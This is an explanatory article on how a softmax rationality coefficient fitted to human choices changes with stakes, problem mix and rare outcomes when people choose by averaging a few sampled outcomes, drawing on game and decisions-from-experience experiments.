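# Why a fitted softmax rationality coefficient shifts when people choose by sampling

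## The softmax coefficient and choice by sampling

In models of human choice, the softmax rule converts the values of several options into the probability that a person picks each one. It has one adjustable number, the softmax coefficient, usually written β. A β of zero describes someone who picks at random, and a very large β describes someone who almost always picks the option with the highest value. Psychologists also call β the inverse temperature or the rationality coefficient, and game theorists write it λ. Researchers fit β to observed choices, compare it between groups of people, and use it to infer people's preferences from their choices.

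Most of these uses treat β as a trait of the person, or at least of the person in a certain kind of task. But a person may choose by a process that has no β, such as thinking of a few possible outcomes of each option and taking the option that came out best. A researcher can still fit a softmax rule to these choices, but the fitted β may change when the choice problems change.

### The rule and its units

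For options with values v₁, v₂ and so on, the softmax rule makes the probability of option i proportional to e raised to the power βvᵢ:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}}$$

With only two options the formula shrinks to a logistic curve in the value gap Δ, the difference between the better option's value and the worse one's:

$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

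If one option is worth €6 and the other €5, the rule gives the better option a probability of 50% at β = 0, 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5. With β at 1, adding a third option worth €4 changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, but the odds of the €6 option against the €5 option stay at about 2.7 to 1.

Franke and Degen explain in *The softmax function* that, for a given β, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values, whatever other options are available. Adding €100 to the value of every option therefore leaves these odds unchanged, while doubling β squares them.

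An exponent has to be a pure number, so β carries a unit of its own, one over the unit of value. A β of 1 per euro is a β of 0.01 per cent, and someone who switches the dataset from euros to cents will see the coefficient fall by a factor of a hundred without anything having happened to anyone. (Paying people ten times as much is a different matter, since that changes the problem they face.)

The unit causes more trouble when the researcher also has to estimate the values, because choices then reveal only the product of β and the value scale. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire notes that econometricians commonly set the coefficient to 1 for this reason and let the estimated values absorb the scale. He warns that the scale still exists and matters when the model is applied in a particular context. The tutorial for HSSM, a software package for fitting models of choice, gives an example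 with 1,000 simulated choices, using β = 2.0 and values that rose by 0.8 for each unit of a stimulus. The fit returned a β of about 5.5 and a slope of about 0.38. Both were far off, yet the predicted choice probabilities closely followed the simulated choices.

The same ambiguity matters in research on depression. A patient who cares less about rewards and one who cares as much but chooses more erratically can produce the same data. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, call value and temperature "two sides of the same coin". They also simulated people choosing between a sure $0.50 and a 50% chance of $1. When choices were noisy enough, the share of risky choices was near one half whatever the simulated person's attitude to risk, so a group with noisier choices could be mistaken for a group with different attitudes to risk.

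A common way around the problem is to define an option's value as its expected payoff in money, which the experimenter knows. β then has a definite unit, one over euros or dollars, so a change in β can no longer come from an arbitrary rescaling of the values, though it may still come from how people choose.

### Choosing from a few draws

Choice by sampling, in its simplest form, is a short procedure:

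1. For each option, draw n possible outcomes independently, each outcome coming up with its true probability.
2. Average the n outcomes of each option.
3. Take the option with the highest average.
4. If several options tie for the highest average, pick one of them at random.

A gamble pays €10 half the time and otherwise nothing, and the alternative is a sure €4. The gamble is worth €5 on average, so the value gap is €1. Someone who draws twice (n = 2) sees an average of €0, €5 or €10 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, and so takes the gamble 75% of the time. More draws make this choice more likely in the long run, but not at every step. The rate is 50% with three draws, 69% with four and 66% with five, where two wins tie with the sure €4.

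For larger n the averages are close to normally distributed, so the chance of taking the better option is roughly Φ(√n·Δ/s). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between one draw from each option. In the example s is €5, and the chance of taking the better option after a hundred draws is about 98%.

The quantity s has no counterpart in the softmax rule. Franke and Degen set out a derivation of that rule that also starts from noise. If each value gets a random error from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale 1/β, and the person picks the option with the highest total, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. These errors have the same typical size for a sure €4 as for a lottery ticket, whereas a person who samples makes no errors about the sure €4 and large ones about the ticket. With two options, the shape of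 the noise matters much less than this difference in size, because bell-shaped and Gumbel errors give very similar choice curves. Certain other sampling procedures yield an exact softmax, but drawing n outcomes and averaging them generally does not.

People can sample from memory, from experience or by mental simulation. Someone picking a restaurant may recall a few past meals at each. Someone choosing between two slot machines may try them a few times before betting real money. Someone who reads that a ticket pays €10 half the time can picture it winning or losing. An experimenter can record every draw a person makes from experience, so n is observable. For memory and simulation, n is hidden, and the researcher has to estimate it from the choices or assume it. Memory may also be biased, if striking events come to mind more easily than dull ones. Someone who reads a description knows that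 a rare prize exists even when none of their imagined draws contains it, and may act on that knowledge.

Sampling is worth taking seriously as an account of choice because people's choices vary in ways that errors of movement or perception do not explain. *Noise in Cognition*, a review by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, reports that people who face the same pair of gambles twice reverse their choice about 25% of the time when the expected values are close. Some of that could be a slow change of taste, such as growing caution over a long session, but more than 14% of repeated choices remain inconsistent after researchers allow for this. Misperception is also an unlikely explanation when the payoffs and probabilities are shown on the screen as numerals. In a perceptual task where people had to combine several cues, Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) repeated identical trials and traced about two-thirds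 of the noise in the answers to randomness in the inference itself.

Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain cannot calculate with full probability distributions and instead works from small samples. The proposal also explains some well-known biases in probability judgment, as well as the noise. In their account, each draw starts from the previous one and tends to resemble it, whereas the four-step procedure above assumes independent draws. Other mechanisms could also explain the noise, including random errors that build up through a calculation and preferences that vary from moment to moment. In one comparison of models of perceptual noise that Sanborn and colleagues cite, simple sampling came third.

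Independent sampling also looks plainly wrong for one kind of choice. Sanborn and colleagues describe a gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, set against one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Both offer the same chance of winning something, but the first offers a better chance of £30. In choices of this sort, people contradict themselves only about 2% to 5% of the time. By calculation, someone who drew a single outcome from each gamble would pick the better one 51% of the time, and ten draws from each would raise that only to about 59%. People must be doing something else here, perhaps noticing that one gamble dominates the other and not sampling at all. The draw-and-average procedure is therefore best treated as a simple, explicit candidate for how people choose in less obvious cases, and as a way to test what happens to β when the softmax rule is false.

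### What a fitted β converges to

Fitting β by maximum likelihood means finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. For each choice in the dataset, the researcher computes the probability that the softmax rule gave to the option the person took, takes its logarithm and adds these up:

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_t\Big[\beta v_{c_t}-\log\sum_j e^{\beta v_{j}}\Big]$$

Here c_t is the option chosen on trial t, and the inner sum runs over the options on that trial. The fitted β maximizes this total. The slope of the total is zero at that β, which means that a softmax chooser with the fitted β would on average collect exactly as much value from these problems as the person did. If the softmax rule is true, the probabilities for single problems will match as well, but if it is false, they may not match even though the average does.

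As the amount of data grows, maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whether or not the model is right. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to something that happens often. The usual reference for this standard result is White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short version of the argument. By the law of large numbers, the average log-probability per choice converges to its expected value, which equals a constant minus the divergence.

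A choice dataset contains many problems, and the divergence has to be averaged over them. Write D(x) for the share of choices that come from problem x, P for the person's true choice probabilities and Q for those of the softmax rule. The fitted coefficient converges to

$$\beta_D=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_x D(x)\sum_i P(i\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(i\mid x)}{Q_\beta(i\mid x)}$$

The best-fitting coefficient for a design is the β that minimizes the total error of the softmax rule in describing the person's choice probabilities, with each problem's error weighted by how often the problem occurs in the dataset. The formula includes both the mix of problems D and the person's way of choosing P, so β can change when D changes and P does not.

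If the person really follows a softmax rule, the mix drops out. Every inner sum is zero at the true β, and no weighting of zeros can move the minimum. A person who samples is another case. Take the gamble from before, with two draws per choice, and vary only the sure amount. Against a sure €4 the person takes the gamble 75% of the time. Against a sure €3 the person also takes it 75% of the time, because an average of €5 beats both. The value gap has doubled, and the choices have not changed. A softmax rule needs β = 1.10 per euro to produce 75% with a gap of €1, and β = 0.55 with a gap of €2. For datasets that mix the two problems, the formula gives the following values, which are again calculations:

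| Choices against a sure €4 | Choices against a sure €3 | Best-fitting β (per euro) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.57 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.55 |

When the choices are split evenly between the two problems, the fitted rule gives 66% for the first and 79% for the second, while the person's true figure is 75% in both. The coefficient also lies closer to 0.55 than to 1.10, because a problem with a larger value gap has more influence on the fit. The researcher would see no warning in the output. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, rightly advise that nonsensical parameter values may be a sign that a model lacks something important, but 1.10 and 0.55 are both sensible values.

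Statisticians have long known the general point from fitting straight lines to curves, where the slope of the best line depends on where along the curve the observations lie. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes the complication to a wrong working model combined with where the data fall. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a fitted quantity well-specified if it stays the same for every distribution of the inputs, which for choice data means every mix of problems. They add that this is an ideal, and that in real data there are only degrees of misspecification.

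Their definition comes with a practical check, which is to refit the model several times, each time giving more weight to a different region of the inputs, and see whether the coefficient changes. When they did this with a regression on homelessness in Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient for the minority share of the population was negative in tracts where that share was low and positive where it was high. For the two gambles above, the check amounts to fitting β separately for each sure amount. This requires a fair number of choices. With 100 per problem, the standard errors are about 0.23 and 0.12, so the difference between 1.10 and 0.55 would only just be distinguishable from chance. A coefficient that stays the same under one reweighting may still change under another.

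Drift in β matters in practice when someone fits it on one collection of problems and uses it on another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a correct model, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best one can do in the worst case when the mix of inputs shifts. For a wrong model, weighting the data can do better in some settings. A researcher with choice data seldom knows whether the model is correct. The formula for the best-fitting coefficient allows β to drift, but when and how much it drifts depends on the problems. If people choose by sampling, which changes to a choice problem shift β?

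## Higher stakes: four games with multiplied payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the choices of someone who averages a few draws and takes the option with the highest average, because the averages stay in the same order. A softmax rule with a fixed β predicts much better choices, since the value gap is now ten times as large. Refitting the rule to the unchanged choices therefore gives a β one tenth as large.

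### How β depends on the stakes

Suppose the payoffs of two options both have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one draw from each then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and with n draws per option and a value gap of Δ, the normal approximation for the chance of taking the better option becomes

$$P(\text{better option})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

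The cumulative normal curve Φ(z) differs by less than one percentage point from a logistic curve with 1.7z in the exponent. Matching that exponent to the βΔ of the softmax rule gives

$$\beta\approx\frac{1.7}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\approx 1.2\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

β does not depend on the value gap Δ, so one β describes this person well for small and large gaps as long as σ and n stay the same and the normal approximation holds. A researcher would then have no reason to doubt the softmax rule. But multiplying all payoffs by k turns Δ into kΔ and σ into kσ. With n unchanged, the choice probability stays the same and β falls to β/k. To keep β constant, √n would have to grow in proportion to k, and n in proportion to k².

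For example, if σ is €10 and n is 5, the formula gives a β of about 0.27 per euro, and the person picks the better option 79% of the time when the gap is €5. Multiplying all payoffs by ten raises the gap to €50 and σ to €100, so the person still picks the better option 79% of the time, but the fitted β falls to 0.027. With the old β of 0.27, softmax would predict fewer than one mistake in 500,000 choices, but the person makes about one in five. For β to stay at 0.27, the person would have to take 500 draws from each option instead of five.

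Multiplying every payoff by k divides the fitted β by exactly k, as long as n stays fixed. This is true for any distribution of payoffs, and for a β fitted to many problems at once. The factor of 1.2, however, depends on the normal approximation.

No rule based only on expected values could reproduce this behavior. Adding €100 to every payoff does not change a sampler's choices, and neither does multiplying every payoff by ten. To match this, a rule that used only the two expected values would have to treat a gap of €1 and a gap of €100 alike. A sampler can respond differently to these gaps because a sampler's choices also depend on the spread of the draws.

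### The four games

Game theorists encountered the same issue with quantal response equilibrium, which predicts play in a game by assuming that each player follows a softmax rule and correctly anticipates the noise in the others' choices. If λ (their symbol for β) is a fixed trait of the players, larger payoffs should change how they play.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested this with eight sessions of 12 students at Caltech, who played each game for 50 rounds. One player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first:

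| Game | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 9, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
| C | 36, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| D | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Game B is game A with the column player's payoffs multiplied by four. Game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D reduces the row player's large prize from 9 to 4.

In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy, each must play so that the other is indifferent between the two options. The row player therefore goes up half the time in all four games. The column player goes left 10% of the time in A, B and C, and 20% of the time in D. Multiplying a player's payoffs does not change these frequencies.

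Multiplying the payoffs does change the quantal response equilibrium. The softmax rule multiplies each payoff by λ, so making payoffs four times as large has the same effect as making λ four times as large, and in these games that should bring play closer to the Nash equilibrium. With λ held at 5.38, the value that fits game A best, the calculated rate at which the row player chooses up is 69% in A and only 55% in B and C. The students in the row role chose up 64% of the time in A, 63% in B and 59% in C.

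McKelvey and colleagues used the model to derive four predictions about the effect of payoff magnitude, but none of the predicted effects was statistically significant. They also fitted λ to each game separately. The last two columns of the next table are not from their paper. They show the λ calculated to reproduce each player's average choices, given the other player's average choices.

| Game | Up | Left | Fitted λ | λ for row player alone | λ for column player alone |
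|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.3% | 24.1% | 5.38 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| B | 63.0% | 24.4% | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| C | 59.4% | 25.7% | 1.97 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| D | 55.0% | 32.8% | 7.33 | 0.31 | 7.2 |

Games A and C give the cleanest comparison, because C's payoffs are A's multiplied by four. The fitted λ was 5.38 in A and 1.97 in C. If λ were a constant trait, it would have stayed at 5.38. If the students had chosen each option as often in C as in A, it would have fallen to a quarter of that, or 1.35, which is much closer to the fitted value. The product of λ and the payoffs, which determines the choices, was about 46% higher in C than in A, whereas a constant λ would have made it 300% higher.

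In game B, the students chose almost exactly as in game A, yet the single λ fitted to both players fell by a factor of seven, from 5.38 to 0.75. This λ fits neither player well because the ratio between their payoffs changed. Only the column player's payoffs differed between A and B, by a factor of four. When λ was fitted separately for each player, the column player's value fell by a factor of 3.7 and the row player's barely changed. This is close to what one would expect if the larger payoffs had no effect on either player's choices. The pattern is less clear in game C, where λ fell by a factor of about seven for the row player and just under three for the column player.

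The separate λs for the two players in game A also differ by a factor of almost ten, although the students came from the same pool. In all four games the player with the larger payoffs has the smaller λ. Sampling would push the λs in that direction, but payoff size alone cannot explain the factor of about 23 between the λs in game D.

McKelvey and colleagues compared quantal response equilibrium with a rival model in which players follow the Nash equilibrium a constant share of the time and otherwise pick at random. The fitted share of Nash play stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 across the four games, while λ varied by a factor of ten. When fit is calculated from the average choices, the rival model also fits A, C and D better than quantal response equilibrium, but B worse.

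The rival model predicts that the row player goes up exactly half the time in every game, but the students went up more often than that in all four. Its parameter is stable mainly because the model ignores the size of the payoffs, which hardly affected the column player's choices either. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the choices of a person who samples, just as it doesn't change those of a person who picks at random with a fixed probability. The stable parameter therefore doesn't show that the students really followed the Nash equilibrium about 60% of the time.

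Multiplying payoffs by four changed choices much less than a constant λ implies. Sampling with a fixed n is one way to get this result, but the experiment did not test sampling. Nobody measured how many possible outcomes the students considered, and McKelvey and colleagues did not fit a model in which players draw outcomes, although later researchers fitted such models to these games.

### Other games with larger payoffs

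Two other experiments also found that stakes had little effect on play. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997), master's students in Delhi played two games in which one player's win was the other's loss. Each player had four options in one game and six in the other. A win paid 5 rupees in some groups and 10 in others, and 20 students played each version for 40 rounds. They earned about 150 rupees on average, when a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about 600, so they had reason to take even the smaller payoffs seriously.

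The number of options affected how far the students departed from equilibrium play, but doubling the payoffs made no material difference. Mookherjee and Sopher also fitted logit models, in which past payoffs determine the probability of each option. The coefficients varied considerably between games and between early and late rounds, with no clear relation to the payoff scale. A change by a factor of two could easily go unnoticed amid that variation, so the experiment is better evidence about the choices than about the coefficient.

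Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018), in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, compared two groups of 47 people who played the same 12 games, one group with all payoffs multiplied by five. The distribution of choices did not differ significantly in any game, and the most common choice was the same in ten of them. If the larger payoffs had no effect on choices, a softmax coefficient fitted to the group with larger payoffs would be one fifth of the other group's coefficient.

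But groups of 47 are too small to rule out moderate effects. In one game, the number of people who picked the third option rose from 6 to 14, yet the test for that game gave a p-value of 0.10. The group with larger payoffs was also less inclined to say it had aimed for the highest payoff in the grid (an average rating of 2.7, against 3.9). This was the only clear difference among ten questions about how people had chosen, so it may be a chance result. Still, people can change their reasons without changing their choices much.

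### People who differ in λ

McKelvey and colleagues proposed a different remedy. They extended quantal response equilibrium to let λ vary between people, and found that the extended model fitted the data significantly better.

A mixed group can look insensitive to stakes even if every member follows a softmax rule with a constant coefficient. Suppose half the members have a β of 0.05, the other half have a β of 5, and everyone chooses between two options with a value gap of 1. The first half would pick the better option 51% of the time and the second half 99% of the time, for an average of 75%. If all payoffs were multiplied by four, the shares would be 55% and almost 100%, for an average of 77%. The average barely rises because the first half still choose almost at random and the second half had almost no room to improve. A researcher who fits one β to the whole group would get 1.11 at the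 low stakes and 0.31 at the high stakes.

So differences between people can make a fitted coefficient fall by nearly as much as sampling can. But in the mixed group, some people should be right almost every time and others should do little better than chance, whereas people who all sample with the same n should each pick the better option about 75% of the time. Repeated choices by the same person can therefore help distinguish between the two explanations, while group averages cannot.

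In a game, what players believe about each other also matters. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, studied two models in which players have different λs. In one, all players know how λ is distributed among them. In the other, players systematically underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. In their experiments, they found evidence for differences in λ, and for this kind of underestimation, in some games but not all.

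These models still treat each person's λ as given. In Friedman (2020), players choose their own λ, at a cost that rises with λ. When one person chooses between two options and this cost rises ever more steeply, larger payoffs always make choices more accurate. The model can still explain why λ falls when payoffs rise, because a larger payoff gap between the options lets a person choose more accurately than before even with a smaller λ. But if accuracy does not improve at all, an optimal choice of λ is not a good explanation. Similarly, a sampler could respond to higher stakes by drawing more outcomes before choosing.

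### Do people draw more when more is at stake?

It seems natural for people to think harder about a choice that matters more. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out how many draws a person should take if each draw takes time that could go toward another choice. The best number is often very small. If a mistake loses as much as a correct choice earns, and acting takes less than ten times as long as one draw, the person does best to draw only once.

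Vul and colleagues expected people to draw more samples when more is at stake, but their basic calculation does not quite imply this. If the only drawback of sampling is the time it takes, and every choice pays k times as much, then earnings per hour are k times as high for every number of samples n, so the best n stays the same. The prediction requires a drawback that does not grow with the stakes, such as boredom or missing something better to do outside the laboratory.

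Suppose each draw has a fixed cost, and a person who has no idea beforehand which option is better weighs that cost against the expected gain from more draws. While the draws are few and not very informative, the expected gain grows in proportion to k√n, and the best n grows in proportion to k², which is exactly the increase that a constant β requires. Once the draws have made it nearly certain which option is better, more draws add little, and the best n grows only in proportion to √k. A tenfold increase in stakes could justify anything from about three times to a hundred times as many draws, depending on how informative the draws already are.

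Vul and colleagues used 25 studies of probability matching to look for an effect of stakes in real choices. In these studies, people repeatedly predict which of two events will happen next. If one event happens 70% of the time, many people predict it about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always predicted it. People would behave this way if they imagined a single outcome each time and predicted it.

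Vul and colleagues summarized the choices in each study with an exponent, L. The odds of predicting an event equal the odds of the event raised to the power L, so people match the probabilities when L is 1 and predict a 70% event about 84% of the time when L is 2. They then converted L into an effective number of draws, assuming that people keep drawing until one event is ahead by L. This number was larger in studies with higher stakes, with a correlation of 0.61 between the logarithm of the stakes and the logarithm of the number of draws (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

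This correlation shows that stakes and the effective number of draws rise together, but not how steeply. For β to remain constant, draws would need to increase by 2% for every 1% increase in stakes, and a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a much smaller increase. Vul and colleagues also measured stakes as the extra money a person could earn by always predicting the likelier event, which is (2p − 1)(1 − p) times the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer, where p is the probability of the likelier event. Two studies with the same pay can therefore have different stakes. Because p also enters the estimate of the number of draws, some of the correlation may have nothing to do with money.

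It is better to count the draws directly. In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) gave students in Basel six choices between two decks of cards. The students could turn over as many cards as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before deciding which deck to draw from for money. Each point was worth 0.05 Swiss francs in the first study and 0.50 francs in the second, which used different students.

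The median number of cards per problem, counting both decks, rose from 11 to 33. By the formula above, a tenfold increase in stakes would reduce β by a factor of about 5.8 with three times as many draws, compared with a factor of 10 if n stayed fixed. To keep β constant, the students would have needed to turn over about 1,100 cards per problem. The increase is close to the threefold minimum from the fixed-cost calculation, but this may well be a coincidence.

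The comparison is imperfect because the second study also asked students to report which outcomes they had seen and estimate how often each had come up. Anyone who expected these questions had another reason to look at more cards. But Hau and colleagues left out 36 of the 264 trials in the first study because the student had not looked at one or both decks, so the median of 11, if anything, overstates how much students looked when little was at stake. It is also unclear whether people who imagine or remember outcomes respond to money the way people who turn over cards do.

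The students drew more cards at the high stakes and chose the deck with the higher expected value more often, but still less than half the time. Averaged over the six problems, the share who chose it rose from 36% at the low stakes to 44% at the high stakes. A softmax rule fitted to either set of choices would have a negative β. Neither the stakes nor the number of draws explains this on its own. All six problems included a rare outcome, which the students never saw in half of the low-stakes trials.

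## Rare outcomes: two gambles with the same gap in expected value

A small sample often misses a rare outcome. If that outcome is a large prize, someone who chooses by sampling will often turn down a gamble worth taking, and the fitted β can fall below zero. If it is a disappointing payoff, the same person will usually take the gamble, and β will be high.

Suppose a person makes two separate choices, each between a sure 3 points and a gamble. The first gamble pays 4 points with probability 0.8, and the second pays 32 points with probability 0.1. Both otherwise pay nothing. Each gamble has an expected value of 3.2 points, which is 0.2 more than the sure option. A softmax rule based on expected payoffs therefore gives both gambles the same probability of being chosen at any given β.

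### Five draws

Suppose a person draws five outcomes from the gamble and compares their average with the sure 3. In the first choice, four wins average 3.2 points and three wins only 2.4, so the person takes the gamble after at least four wins:

$$5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5=0.737$$

In the second choice a single win is enough, because one prize of 32 in five draws averages 6.4 points. The probability of at least one win is

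$$1-(0.9)^5=0.410$$

When every choice has the same value gap, the fitted β is the log odds of choosing the better option, divided by that gap. This gives about 5.2 per point for the first gamble and about −1.8 for the second. The person always takes the option with the higher average in the draws, even though a negative β would normally describe someone who prefers less money.

The second β is negative because the prize does not appear in 59% of sets of five draws, and the gamble then looks worthless. In the other 41%, the gamble looks worth at least 6.4 points, twice its real value. The estimates are right on average, but each choice depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 3, so the person rejects the gamble 59% of the time. In the first gamble, the rare outcome is the zero. A third of sets of five draws contain no zero, which makes the gamble look better than it is. Another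 41% contain just one zero, and their average equals the true 3.2 points. The person takes the gamble in both cases.

The two gambles also differ in spread. A single draw has a standard deviation of 1.6 points in the first gamble and 9.6 in the second. The normal approximation, in which the gambles differ only in spread, predicts choice rates of 61% and 52%, or a β of about 2.2 and 0.4. The greater spread alone would therefore lower β for the second gamble but keep it positive. β becomes negative because the distribution of the draws is skewed, which the normal approximation leaves out.

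Because the value gap is the same in both choices, the best-fitting β for a dataset that mixes them is the one that reproduces the average choice rate. If half the choices involve the first gamble, the average rate is 57% and β is about 1.5. If 90% do, β is about 4.3, and if 10% do, it is about −1.2. At 28%, β is about 0, which means the fitted rule predicts that either option is equally likely to be chosen.

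### More draws

More draws make it less likely that the person misses the prize. The next table gives the calculated choice rates and fitted coefficients for other sample sizes:

| Draws | Takes first gamble | Takes second gamble | β, first gamble | β, second gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 6.9 | −11.0 |
| 5 | 74% | 41% | 5.2 | −1.8 |
| 7 | 58% | 52% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 68% | 65% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
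| 11 | 62% | 30% | 2.4 | −4.2 |
| 20 | 72% | 61% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 89% | 55% | 10.5 | 1.0 |

The two coefficients nearly agree at ten draws but have opposite signs again at eleven. One prize in ten draws averages 3.2 points, but one in eleven averages 2.9, so a person who draws eleven times must see two prizes to prefer the gamble. A smaller drop follows between 21 and 22 draws, when the person starts to need three prizes.

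The chance of never drawing the prize falls from 59% with five draws to 12% with twenty and almost zero with a hundred. With a hundred draws, β is no longer negative, but the two coefficients still differ by a factor of ten. A person who has seen the prize several times can still misjudge how often it comes up, and with a prize of 32, a small misjudgment matters. Even after 1,000 draws, the person would take the second gamble only about 75% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the first. Larger samples therefore remove the error from missing the prize fairly quickly, but the difference due to spread lasts much longer.

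### What people choose after drawing

These two gambles come from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), which gave six choices of this kind to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the option behind that button. As in the card experiment by Hau and colleagues, drawing was free and unlimited, and the final choice paid 2 cents per point. In each group, 25 students faced each choice. The coefficients in brackets are calculated from the published choice rates.

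| Gamble, against a sure 3 | Sampler with five draws | Students who drew | Students who read a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 74% (β = 5.2) | 88% (β = 10.0) | 36% (β = −2.9) |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 41% (β = −1.8) | 20% (β = −6.9) | 48% (β = −0.4) |

The choices of students who drew samples differed between the two gambles in the same direction as the sampler's, and by more. The choices of students who read a description did not, so averaging a few imagined draws at the stated probabilities explains their choices poorly.

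The students drew about seven outcomes per option. With seven independent draws, they should have taken the first gamble 58% of the time and the second 52%, but they took them 88% and 20% of the time. Much of the discrepancy comes from the outcomes they happened to see. In the first choice, 24 of the 25 students saw the zero less often than its probability implied. In the second, 18 of the 25 never saw the 32, compared with about 12 expected from seven draws each. Their choices closely followed their draws. One of the 19 who saw the 32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with four of the other six. The experiment supports the direction of the effect that the sampling account predicts, but luck, or the students' decisions about when to stop drawing, may have exaggerated its size.

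Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analyzed 80 datasets with about 45,000 choices that people made after drawing outcomes. When people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, the choice rates of those who drew outcomes differed by about 20 percentage points from those of people who read descriptions, in the direction expected if those who drew outcomes neglected rare ones. The difference was larger for rarer outcomes. It was much smaller when both options were gambles, possibly because each then had a rare outcome to overlook.

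People drew a median of 14 samples in total across both options when one was a sure amount, and 22 when both were gambles. When people decided for themselves when to stop, at least one possible outcome never came up in 36% of trials. A β fitted to such choices can easily depend on whether the unseen outcome was good or bad.

Wulff and colleagues also checked how often people chose the option with the higher average in their draws. The typical rate was 89% when a person had missed an outcome, but only 66% when the person had seen every outcome. A strict draw-and-average rule would give 100% in both cases, apart from ties, so people must add noise of their own, forget some of what they saw, or weigh the outcomes in some other way.

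Researchers have disagreed about how much of the difference between drawing and reading comes from unrepresentative draws. Fox and Hadar suggested that such draws account for it. In reply, Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare outcomes too little weight even apart from unrepresentative draws. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues suggests that both contribute. They picked out trials in which the observed frequencies came within 10% of the true probabilities. Of the six choice problems with enough such trials, five still showed a difference between drawing and reading in the expected direction. That difference could also arise because people who read descriptions give rare outcomes too much weight.

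### Small samples or recent outcomes

Someone who relies heavily on the latest outcomes will neglect rare ones too. A person who considers only the last outcome takes the first gamble 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the same rates as someone who draws a single outcome at random. Average choice rates, and a β fitted to them, cannot distinguish the two explanations, so a researcher has to check whether choices depend on the order of the outcomes.

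Hertwig and colleagues did this by splitting each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The option with the higher average in the later half matched the final choice 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier half. In the meta-analysis, however, the later half predicted choices better only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One explanation is that people stop soon after a run of draws leads them to a choice. The last draws would then agree with that choice without having any greater weight in memory.

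A more direct comparison comes from an experiment by Yakobi, Cohen, Naveh and Erev, who asked 246 online workers to choose among three keys 100 times in each of two or three conditions. After every choice, the workers saw the results for all three keys. Two of the keys usually gave between 1 and 2 points, but one had a 3% chance of a 20-point loss and the other a 6% chance. The conditions differed in the tax on the key with the 3% risk.

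Spektor and Wulff (2021) explained these choices with a running average. Each new payoff moves a key's value a fraction α of the way toward that payoff, so when α is close to 1, the value depends almost entirely on the latest payoff. The fitted α was at least 0.85 for about 32% of the workers. Spektor and Wulff concluded that the neglect of rare losses came mainly from a minority's extreme reliance on the latest outcome, not from small samples.

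Three of the four original researchers then reanalyzed the data in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022). They gave both explanations the same choice rule, in which a person picks a key at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the key with the highest estimated value. The estimate was a running average in one model and, in the other, the mean payoff from a few past trials drawn at random from all those the person had seen. They fitted each model to a worker's choices at some tax levels and used it to predict the same worker's choices at another.

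The sampling model predicted choices better than the running average for 64% of the workers. Its total log-likelihood was −51,961, against −58,326 for the running average. These totals imply that the sampling model gave the key a worker actually chose an average probability of 41% (a geometric mean), compared with 36% for the running average and 33% for guessing among three keys. The sampling model was clearly better, but neither model was good at predicting a person's individual choices in a new condition.

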